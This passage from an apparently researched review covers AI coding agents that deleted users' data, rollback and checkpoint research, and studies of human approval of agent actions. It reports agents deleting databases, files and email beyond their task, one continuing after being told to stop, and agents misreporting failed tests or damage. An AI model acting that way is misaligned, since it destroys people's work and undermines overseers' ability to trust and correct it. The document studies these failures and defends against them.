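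| Baude, November 2026 | Correct page numbers | Not reported | None reported | He restored everything from Dropbox |

In the four agent cases with a known cause, the damage came from a command, a script or an API request. File copies like the ones Claude Code keeps would have recovered little or nothing, because they miss most changes made by shell commands. Replit's checkpoints also covered the database.

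Only Guillemot's request involved deleting files, and he meant temporary ones. The other users wanted an app, a working test environment, a set of repairs and some page numbers. Their agents deleted things along the way, to clear space for a new copy or get past an error. A user therefore can't judge the risk of a session from the request alone.

Written instructions failed in three of the cases, and TechRadar describes a similar failure with email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had worked well on a small test inbox. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. Crane concludes that a model can ignore instructions, so limits have to be enforced by the API and the token. His own case supports this, since a token that could only manage domains would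 have prevented the deletion. But Guillemot's script had a limit written in code, and that limit applied only to commands run through the script.

Recovery depended mostly on where the other copies were stored. Craig's Git history was inside the project folder and was deleted with it. PocketOS's ordinary backups were tied to the volume, so the request that deleted the volume also made them inaccessible to Crane. The copies that saved Lemkin, Crane and Baude were on a company's servers, behind an interface that the agent either could not use or did not try. That protection may fail, because an agent that finds a token with access to everything may also find one that can delete backups. Railway has since had to delay backup deletions separately from volume deletions.

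People also relied on the agent's account of the damage, which was not always accurate. Baude's agent correctly described the damage and suggested the service that had the files. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. In a May 2026 forum post, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, the customer danniel-porto reported that Railway's own agent claimed to have erased a volume and advised finding a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both of the agent's changes as "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. No employee confirmed the bot's reading in the thread, but Railway's agent does hold destructive changes for the user to review before they run.

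Both of those mistakes made the loss look worse than it was. That can still do harm, because someone who believes a deletion is permanent may start rebuilding by hand or overwrite disk space that still holds recoverable files. Crane lost a day this way, although he was misled by Railway's interface and the company's silence. It is safer to ask the host, check the service's version history and stop writing to the disk before accepting an agent's claim that files can't be recovered.

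An agent's explanation of why it deleted something deserves even less trust. Crane treats his agent's "confession" as testimony, and press coverage of Lemkin's case quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far and in response to an angry question. It can correctly list the commands it ran, because those are in the conversation. But the reasons it gives may be only a plausible story, and neither case includes a test of them.

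### How much do these reports prove?

These cases show that agents can destroy data during ordinary tasks. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the companies involved confirmed the central facts. Each of the other cases rests largely on one person's post. No outside party has published an examination of Guillemot's or Craig's machine, and Craig's post has been deleted, so the two TechRadar articles cannot easily be checked against it.

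Corrections also spread more slowly than first reports. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and it still describes three months of lost reservations. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss" among the harms. Anyone counting permanent losses from entries like this would wrongly include one that Railway had reversed.

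These reports don't show how often agents destroy files, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. How alarming five cases in sixteen months are depends on whether people ran ten thousand sessions or a billion. Estimating the rate requires session logs, which include the uneventful sessions. A fair comparison would also need to include cases where people deleted their own files, as antjanlaban apparently did.

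Press coverage also favors accidents that are easy to notice. A missing database or an empty folder is obvious within hours, and a chatbot's apology makes a good headline. If Baude's agent had left his files in place but changed a correct page number to a wrong one, he might have noticed the error only while teaching a class, or not at all.

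## Can rollback reach beyond the files an agent edited?

Rollback can reach further than the checkpoints in today's coding tools. Research systems can restore an agent's conversation, its whole working folder and its running programs to an earlier state. They cannot take back anything that another person or company has already received. The usual remedy then is a new action that offsets the old one, though some effects have no remedy.

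### Why a restore cannot recall what has left

Computer scientists met this limit long before language models, in distributed systems, where several computers work together by exchanging messages. A machine that crashes can restart from a saved state, and the other machines can go back with it if they saved theirs. But the system cannot take back a printed page or banknotes from a cash machine, so before it releases any output, it must make sure that no later crash will force it back to a point before the release. Researchers call this the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini and a 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues for the problem, and describes agent checkpoints as a new case of it.

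The classic remedy is to delay output until the system has saved enough to recover the state that produced it. A bank can record a withdrawal before the cash machine pays out, so that a later crash does not erase the debit.

This protects against crashes because the withdrawal itself was correct. Saving the harness's state doesn't help when an agent emails the wrong price list to 300 customers, because the email was already wrong when it was sent. Holding the email back would help only if someone spotted the mistake during the wait, so the wait has to be long enough for a person to check, which takes much longer than writing to disk. Mail programs with an "undo send" button wait a few seconds, which is enough to catch a missing attachment but probably not a wrong price. Railway's 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes gives people a more realistic amount of time.

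### Offsetting an action instead of erasing it

Databases have long used transactions to abandon work that fails halfway. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. Until the transaction commits, other users normally don't see its changes, and the database can discard them.

An agent's task is hard to run as a single database transaction. The task may last an hour, and during that time the database would have to block other users from the same records or reject conflicting changes. A transaction in one company's database also cannot include an email or a card payment at a bank.

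In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. For each step that may need reversing, the programmer also writes a compensating action, a new action that offsets the original. If the series stops after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full history is T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

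For example, an agent is booking a business trip from an account holding €1,000. It pays €200 for a hotel room and then finds that every train is full. Meanwhile, a customer has paid €50 into the account, so the balance is €850. Restoring the balance saved before the booking would set it to €1,000 and erase the customer's payment. Canceling the room and refunding the €200 gives the correct balance of €1,050.

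Refunding a hotel booking that an agent made does not restore everything to its earlier state. The bank statement still shows the charge and the refund, and the hotel may have turned another guest away while the agent held the room. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted this because a compensation only has to reverse the meaning of a step, not restore every value. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses refunds, and nothing can compensate for a stranger having read a confidential document.

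A saga's programmer knows the steps beforehand, but an agent decides them as it goes, so pairing compensations with tools is more practical than pairing them with tasks. For example, whoever gives an agent a payment tool would also supply a refund tool.

### Letting the agent act first

The proposal to let agents act first and have people check afterwards dates to at least 2024, when Patil, Zhang and colleagues published *GoEX*, a design for software that runs actions chosen by a language model. They observed that people usually had to approve a model's output before it took effect, and argued that judging an action by its result is often easier. For example, someone who cannot read a database command may still see that it deleted the wrong meeting from their calendar.

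Checking afterwards is reasonable only if a wrong action does limited harm, so GoEX combines two protections. Undo covers actions that the software can reverse. For the rest, damage confinement restricts what the agent can reach so that the worst outcome is acceptable to the user. The prototype covered requests to online services, databases and files.

The argument is strongest for actions with visible results, such as a calendar entry, and weaker for silent corruption. Confinement also depends on someone knowing what the agent's permissions allow. Crane believed his token could only manage web domains, so he would probably have judged the possible damage acceptable.

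### Rewinding the agent and its files together

In GoEX, a person looks at the result and decides whether to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) lets the agent decide while it is still working. Its software sits between the agent and its tools and records every model call and tool call.

Each checkpoint is a pair, dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the agent's context at step t (all the input available to the model) and sₜ is the state of the working folder at that step. Saving both together avoids the mismatches that come from restoring only one. The software keeps the file copies in a shadow repository, as Cline does, and adds a commit after every model call and tool call.

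A rewind goes as follows:

1. The agent decides that it is stuck and asks for a list of restore points. The software shows up to 80, each with a summary of what the model wrote, which tools ran and which files changed before the model's next output.
2. The agent picks a point and writes a note to its earlier self about what it tried, which assumptions proved false and what to try instead.
3. The software ends the run, restores the folder and starts a new process with the conversation as it stood at that point.
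4. It adds the new note, and the notes from any earlier rewinds, to the restored conversation.

The software reads the earlier model answers and tool results from its log instead of calling the model and tools again, so an email the agent sent before the restore point is not sent a second time. An email sent after that point has still reached its recipient, but the agent no longer has a record of sending it unless the note mentions it.

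The restore covers only the working folder. It does not undo network requests or changes at online services, and it leaves running programs as they are. Even inside the folder, the software does not save the project's Git history if `.git` is at the top level, so the agent's commits remain after a rewind restores the files. Only 2 of the 82 test tasks had this layout, but it is normal when a programmer starts an agent in a project's main folder.

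### How well does AgentRewind work?

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program runs the checks and reports only the first requirement that fails. The agent succeeds when all the requirements pass, and the run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

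In one task, passwords have leaked into a project's Git history, and some colleagues' unfinished work has been lost because someone deleted the branches that led to it. The agent must remove the passwords and recover the work. Removing the passwords completely requires purging all commits that no branch leads to, including those that hold the lost work, so an agent that purges them before recovering the work destroys it permanently.

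The main experiment compared four strategies with two OpenAI models. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

| Strategy | What the agent can do after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keep working from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with Experiences | Start over, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
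| Safety Review | Keep working, while a small model vets every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Keep working or return to a chosen earlier point, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind outperforms Continue by 25.6 percentage points. Restarting with a record of past failures gains 15.8 of those points, so keeping the good part of an attempt accounts for at most the remaining 9.8. With the smaller model, AgentRewind and restarting did not differ statistically significantly in completed tasks after correction for multiple tests.

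Safety Review's poor result with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about reviewing actions in general, because the reviewer was a model with only about 4 billion parameters and the software blocked an action whenever it could not read the reviewer's answer.

An astronomy task shows why keeping part of an attempt can help. The agent had to repair a software library for FITS, an image format, and then catalog some sample files. Six of the samples were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. Under Continue, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones. It made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. It finished with 9 of 10 requirements met. Restarting restored the originals each time but discarded the finished repair, and after 26 restarts the agent had met 8. With AgentRewind, the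 agent made the same mistake, returned to just before the catalog step and met all 10.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation stays as it was, files go back | 65.9% |
| No rewind at all (Continue) | 62.2% |
| Both go back, but without notes | 51.2% |
| Files stay as they were, conversation goes back | 43.9% |

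Two of the partial versions did worse than an agent that could not rewind. The worst restored the conversation but not the files, an option that Claude Code and Cline offer. This supports the concern about mismatched files and conversations, although a user who tells the agent what is in the files may avoid much of the harm. The version without notes probably did poorly because the experiment used settings that make a model choose nearly the same output each time, so an agent that returned to an earlier conversation with nothing new in it would tend to repeat its mistake.

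In another test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed under Continue and gave each a second attempt from the same state. Agents that could only continue completed 8% of them. Agents that could rewind completed 30%, so most runs still failed even with rewinding.

Users would probably see a smaller gain than the one on MettleBench. The same team built the system and the benchmark, and the tasks deliberately include requirements that interfere with each other and steps that ordinary tools cannot reverse. Each task can still be solved without rewinding, and the advantage was modest on tasks that took few steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1% and Continue 78.7%, a difference of about four tasks. Restarting did worse than both, at 70.8%.

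In the experiments, a program also checked every submission and reported to the agent whether the work had failed and where. Users often lack such a check. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks like this to detect when it is stuck. In the earlier rename example, where the tests passed but the `payload` field was wrong, the agent would have had no reason to rewind.

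### What should the agent remember afterwards?

Rollback alone may not help, both because a model can repeat its mistake and because the agents may return to a faulty plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to its annotations, restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

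A note from the failed attempt can also mislead. For example, an agent in a simulated house might take a key from a kitchen drawer, unlock the cellar, get stuck and return to a moment before it found the key. The note "I have the key" would then be false, but "the key is in the kitchen drawer" would still be true and save the agent a search.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, designed a recovery system around this distinction. Its memory has four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest attempt failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored checkpoint. Facts and past achievements accumulate, but each new explanation of a failure replaces the previous one, since the cause of one failure may not apply under other conditions.

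Their system also differs from AgentRewind in who decides to roll back. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, makes the decision. The reviewer also inspects the work on its own schedule. By default, the next inspection comes after 4 + (1 − ρ) × 4 steps, where ρ is the reviewer's rating of the urgency from 0 to 1. With a rating of 0.75, the next inspection comes after five steps.

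Scheduled reviews make sense because agents often miss their own errors. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. If the reviewer decides to roll back, it first finds a stretch of work that probably contains the cause of the obstacle. It then picks the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

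Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. With each of three models, it had the highest average success rate, between 3.0 and 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative. On the science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the full system succeeded in 76.8% of cases, compared with 67.9% for an agent without any recovery system. The success rate was 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review, 70.5% with lessons but no rollback, and 69.4% with rollback but no lessons.

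Intervening more often did not help by itself. A version that combined the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals reviewed and rolled back more often, but succeeded in only 69.0% of cases.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a system free to choose any restore point can do at least as well as one with fewer choices. The proof assumes the best possible choices, and a real reviewer may choose badly. They did not test their system against AgentRewind, so it is unclear whether the reviewer and the structured memory improve on an agent's own decisions and notes. Their results also don't show whether rollback can handle emails or payments, because the tests used simulated houses and laboratories, which a program can reset completely.

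### Saving running programs as well as files

Neither system restores programs running on a real computer. If an agent spends twenty minutes loading data into a program's memory and then overwrites that data by mistake, no file has changed, so a file checkpoint can't restore it.

Process snapshots cover this case. CRIU, a Linux tool, can freeze a running program, write its memory and a list of its open files to disk, and later resume it from that point. According to Zhuang and colleagues, DeltaBox (Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the sandboxes in which agents work, so that it rolls back files and running programs together. Dong and colleagues say its checkpoints and rollbacks take milliseconds.

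Snapshot speed matters if the software saves after every step. In the MettleBench tests, runs with the slowest model averaged 337 recorded steps. Saving would add more than five and a half minutes to such a run if each snapshot took one second, but less than two seconds if each took five milliseconds.

If the database in the discount-code session had been running inside the sandbox, restoring a snapshot of the whole sandbox would have brought back the `discount` column and its contents along with the code. But the database was on a separate server, which a sandbox snapshot does not cover. A restored program may even try to resume an exchange with a server whose state has changed since the snapshot.

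### Checking whether a restore is safe

External effects also make restoring a checkpoint risky, because the agent returns to its state before it acted. Wang and colleagues point out that the resumed agent may repeat an external action in a different form, which a check for duplicates can miss.

In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (August 2026), Zheng, Song and colleagues treat this as a question that a program can answer before the restore takes effect. In their example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored files contain no trace of the approval or the payment, so a harness that relied on them might ask for the same approval twice or let the agent pay L as well.

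The proposed checker uses a separate record that the agent cannot change. It covers restores, forks (which split a task into alternative branches) and merges (which rejoin branches). The checker lists every way the task could still finish without breaking the rules, then removes any way of proceeding that could make a required result impossible to reach. The harness may proceed within the options that remain. If there are none, the checker refuses and produces a proof that no safe option exists.

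The checker can reject a merge even when every plan looks harmless by itself. A company might normally require approval before a software release but, in an emergency, allow the release first and a report afterward. Suppose a merge must keep both options open. If the agent releases first, the normal plan can only finish in the forbidden order, with approval after the release. If the harness blocks an early release, the emergency plan becomes impossible. No rule can both prevent the forbidden order and allow the emergency plan, so the checker rejects the merge.

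Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker is exact, meaning that it accepts a change if and only if some set of rules could carry it out safely. They also prove that its answer includes every safe order of actions, and that the guarantee survives later changes and restarts. They checked central parts of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. An exact answer requires a record of four things:

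- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which tool calls refer to the same real-world action
- which actions the harness has already authorized, and how far each call has progressed
- which rules apply to a call that was under way when the change happened.

Leaving any of these out can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, a log may show that the school approved "purchase 42" and that the restored agent is now requesting approval. Without a link between the two, the harness cannot determine whether this is the old request or a new purchase that needs its own approval.

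The proofs apply to a system in which every tool call passes through trusted software. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can contact a server by another route, leaving the record incomplete. Someone must also write the purchasing rules and specify which calls count as the same action. Reversing the payment to supplier R would still require a refund, even with a perfect checker.

### How much research deals with rollback?

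Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, such as memories, permissions and unfinished jobs. They found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or about 6%. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The count of 27 combines three kinds of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a remembered fact.
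- Workflow rollback compensates for a task of several steps that stopped partway.
- External-effect rollback reverses something that has already happened elsewhere, such as a payment.

Ding and colleagues do not count the three separately, but they report that external-effect rollback is rarer than the total suggests. The total is an estimate. When a second person classified a sample of 236 works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either of them had marked as including rollback. Even if the true number were twice the total, it would be 54 of 435, or about 12%.

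The survey covers publications up to June 2026, so it misses AgentRewind and the work by Yu and colleagues. It also covers research papers, not products, and many coding tools have some form of checkpoint. These gaps suggest that rollback of files and conversations is more common than 6% implies. They give much less reason to think so for payments and bookings, because undoing those depends on compensating actions, and Ding and colleagues found transactions or compensation for agents in only a handful of works.

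## How closely do people supervise agents, and does undo change that?

People approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do. In one large experiment, they approved most of the dangerous commands too. Experienced users often turn off approval prompts and step in when something looks wrong. Undo might make this looser supervision safe enough, or it might lead people to watch even less. No published study appears to have measured which effect is larger.

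### Two arguments about undo

*Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, a List Apart article for web designers, argues for undo on the grounds that people who repeatedly see a warning learn to dismiss it without thinking. Making the warning more prominent only makes them want to get rid of it faster. With agents, the similar tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many is called approval fatigue.

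Undo lets a person judge the result once instead of approving each step. In the rename example, rather than approve two hundred edits one by one, a programmer with a reliable restore could let the agent finish, read the diff, try the program and put everything back if the result was wrong. The GoEX paper also argues for judging an agent's actions by their results.

Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, made a stronger version of the objection that undo encourages sloppy habits. They argued that people with undo try things they would otherwise avoid, so they make more mistakes, including some that undo can't fix. Some economists similarly expected seat belts to make drivers take more risks.

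Dix and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft Word 5.1. A user who deleted text by accident could normally get it back, even after scrolling or changing to page view. But if the user had switched to outline view in the meantime, Word disabled the undo command. Dix and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that undo worked 99% of the time. They claimed that such an undo would cause some losses that more careful users would have avoided, but not that it was worse than having no undo.

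Undo could do more harm than good if it makes people less careful. Let *u* be the share of mistakes that people notice and reverse, and *k* the factor by which mistakes multiply because people are less careful. If every mistake does the same harm, and nobody could repair any of them without undo, then undo increases the total harm only when *k* is greater than 1 / (1 − *u*).

| Share of mistakes noticed and reversed | Increase in mistakes that cancels the benefit |
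|---|---|
| 99% | 100 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many |
| 50% | Twice as many |
| 20% | 1.25 times as many |

Undo would have left Word's users worse off only if it had made them extremely careless. An agent's user is nearer the bottom of the table if the agent works mostly through shell commands that the checkpoint misses, or if its mistakes are hard to see. In the last row, letting through a quarter more mistakes cancels everything undo saves.

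Undo can also cause losses directly. Word 6 let users undo up to 100 steps and redo them if they had gone too far, but typing anything after an undo discarded the redo list. Dix and colleagues describe a user who accidentally goes back to a blank page, reaches for the redo button and brushes the space bar, which makes the loss permanent. They suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo. Thirty years later, Copilot CLI's rewind has a similar weakness, since it permanently removes snapshots made after the point the user returns to.

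### Do people read permission prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure the company later raised to 97%. This doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most prompts are for harmless actions, such as running a test, and someone who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97%. To find out whether people are reading, researchers have to include prompts that should be rejected.

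Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

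The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran Auto mode's action classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
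|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed. They might do better if the classifier handled routine cases and they saw a prompt only once or twice a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

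The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed so many, because they missed about five out of six even at the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, failed to recognize the danger, or seen no reason to worry about a test environment.

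That last possibility makes 13.6% a doubtful estimate for programmers working on their own projects, who would suffer the loss themselves. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and it's hard to say which effect is stronger.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, but would also have blocked every legitimate one. Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, which suggests that it wasn't rejecting everything. There is no matching figure for the testers.

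Real mistakes may also be less obvious than the planted ones. In the same earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August experiment is therefore better evidence about how people ordinarily respond to approval prompts than about careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

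Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them to justify making Auto mode the default for paying customers. In the same announcement, it promotes leaving its models to run for hours and says that business customers who use Auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. That doesn't make the experiment wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design flaws to explain. But a replication by researchers who don't sell agents, using the participants' own projects, would be more convincing.

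Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. The company used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions, the agent had done something at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

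Many users see few permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

People look harder at plans than at individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This might be because people pay more attention to one important decision than to dozens of small ones. A plan is also easier to disagree with, since someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

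Auto mode already depends on the idea that undo can replace approval. According to Anthropic, it allows edits to files inside the project without a prompt or a classifier check, partly because the user can review them later with version control. That is reasonable if the user does review them. The faulty `payload` edit in the rename example would be applied unchecked, and only someone reading the diff would catch it.

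### What changes as users gain experience?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions by users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn here runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic attributes the rise to a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it goes wrong.

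This is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of how closely people supervise an agent, because someone can interrupt often out of impatience without reading a diff. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

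The comparison by experience also can't separate people who changed their habits from careful people who used the product less. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Some of the increase may just be users finding the setting that turns off approval requests, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

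These figures don't show the effect of undo either, because Anthropic introduced checkpoints on September 29, ten days after the first of these users signed up. Almost all the sessions took place with undo available. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. That growth began at about the time checkpoints arrived, but it can't be confidently attributed to undo, because Anthropic says users were also attempting more ambitious tasks and gaining trust in the product, and there was no comparison group without checkpoints.

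The same study estimated how often agents do things that can't be undone, using 998,481 tool calls sampled from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Claude examined each call and the surrounding conversation, and judged that 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible. It also judged that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. An estimated 67% of calls on the most complex tasks had a person involved, compared with 87% on the simplest.

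The 0.8% is a share of actions, and a task can contain many. At that rate, a task with 100 tool calls would have 0.8 irreversible actions on average. The rate varies with the work, though, because an agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions all day, while one that edits code may never take any. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the conversation, which often doesn't reveal whether a backup exists. The PocketOS deletion looked permanent to everyone involved until Railway recovered the data.

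### How often do programmers object?

Users make most corrections by typing another message after the agent has stopped, and interruptions are only a small part. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Sessions average about 110 tool calls, so a task with 100 calls is not unusual.

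In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for a combined 50.2%. Pushback means that the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model did the labeling, after the researchers compared several models with human experts. The first release of the data, in April, gave 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback, and other researchers still quote those numbers.

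Baumann and colleagues found that Claude stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call the low rate surprising. Anthropic had found in its own data that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and Baumann and colleagues don't resolve the difference. The developers they studied are early adopters who volunteered their logs, and may write more precise instructions than most people do.

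About 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Most of the rest was code that the user decided not to keep. So people don't accept everything, but they may not have inspected what they kept. Someone may discard whole attempts until the program looks right on screen, then commit the code without reading it.

Baumann and colleagues define "vibe coding" as sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Vibe coders kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote some. The researchers note that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny.

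The security results suggest that people check vibe-coded work less closely. An automated scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written code and 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Yet users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session, probably because people object to problems they can see when they run the program, and security flaws usually aren't visible then. Vibe coders may also work on different kinds of projects, where such flaws are more common.

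### What happens when an agent goes wrong?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the objections. It combined 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to public projects using the tool SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation. The first pass produced 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted 93% as genuine. GPT-5.4 then labeled how much damage each episode had done.

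| Result of the episode | Share of 16,118 |
|---|---|
| Cost only effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Impossible to tell | 0.91% |

The 0.07% corresponds to 11 episodes. In one kind of case, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another, it published a software release without asking. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project. Agents run from the command line caused a larger share of this outside damage than agents built into a code editor.

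Of the 1,372 episodes that damaged something, 1,361 (about 99%) were easy to reverse. In the earlier calculation of repaired faults, *r* was the share of noticed faults that people can restore. If *r* is already about 99% for ordinary coding, better undo can add almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from raising *n*, the share of faults that people notice.

However, that conclusion depends on the damage labels, which were the least reliable in the study. In a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts' final decision about the level of damage in only 64%, and the two experts agreed with each other in 71%. The split between harmless and harmful episodes could therefore be far off, but permanent damage would be common only if a great many labels were wrong in the same direction.

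The larger difficulty is that the study has no information about *n*. Its 16,118 episodes leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, since these produced no objection, and mistakes that a developer fixed quietly by hand or with an undo button. Tang and colleagues excluded both on purpose because they had no reliable way to find them in the logs. The 0.07% is therefore not the share of an agent's mistakes that do lasting harm.

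Mistakes that the agent reports as successes are probably the easiest to miss. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. This figure includes only the false reports that a developer caught. Their share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems per message fell.

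Developers also had to start most of the repairs. Only 9.33% of episodes ended with a visible solution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, while in 2.99% the agent corrected itself and in 5.52% the developer took over. Problems in the other episodes may also have been fixed, since people seldom write to an agent to confirm that its last fix worked.

The 91.49% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the episodes. Each episode required an objection from the developer, so the sample excludes mistakes that an agent fixed after seeing an error message, before the developer reacted. The true share of mistakes that agents correct on their own must be higher than 2.99%, perhaps much higher.

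When an agent had done more than the user wanted, developers took over in 13.33% of the cases with a visible solution, more often than for any other kind of problem. Tang and colleagues think this is because clicking the undo button is easier than describing what the agent should reverse. Most such clicks leave no trace in the conversation, so people probably use undo more than the logs show.

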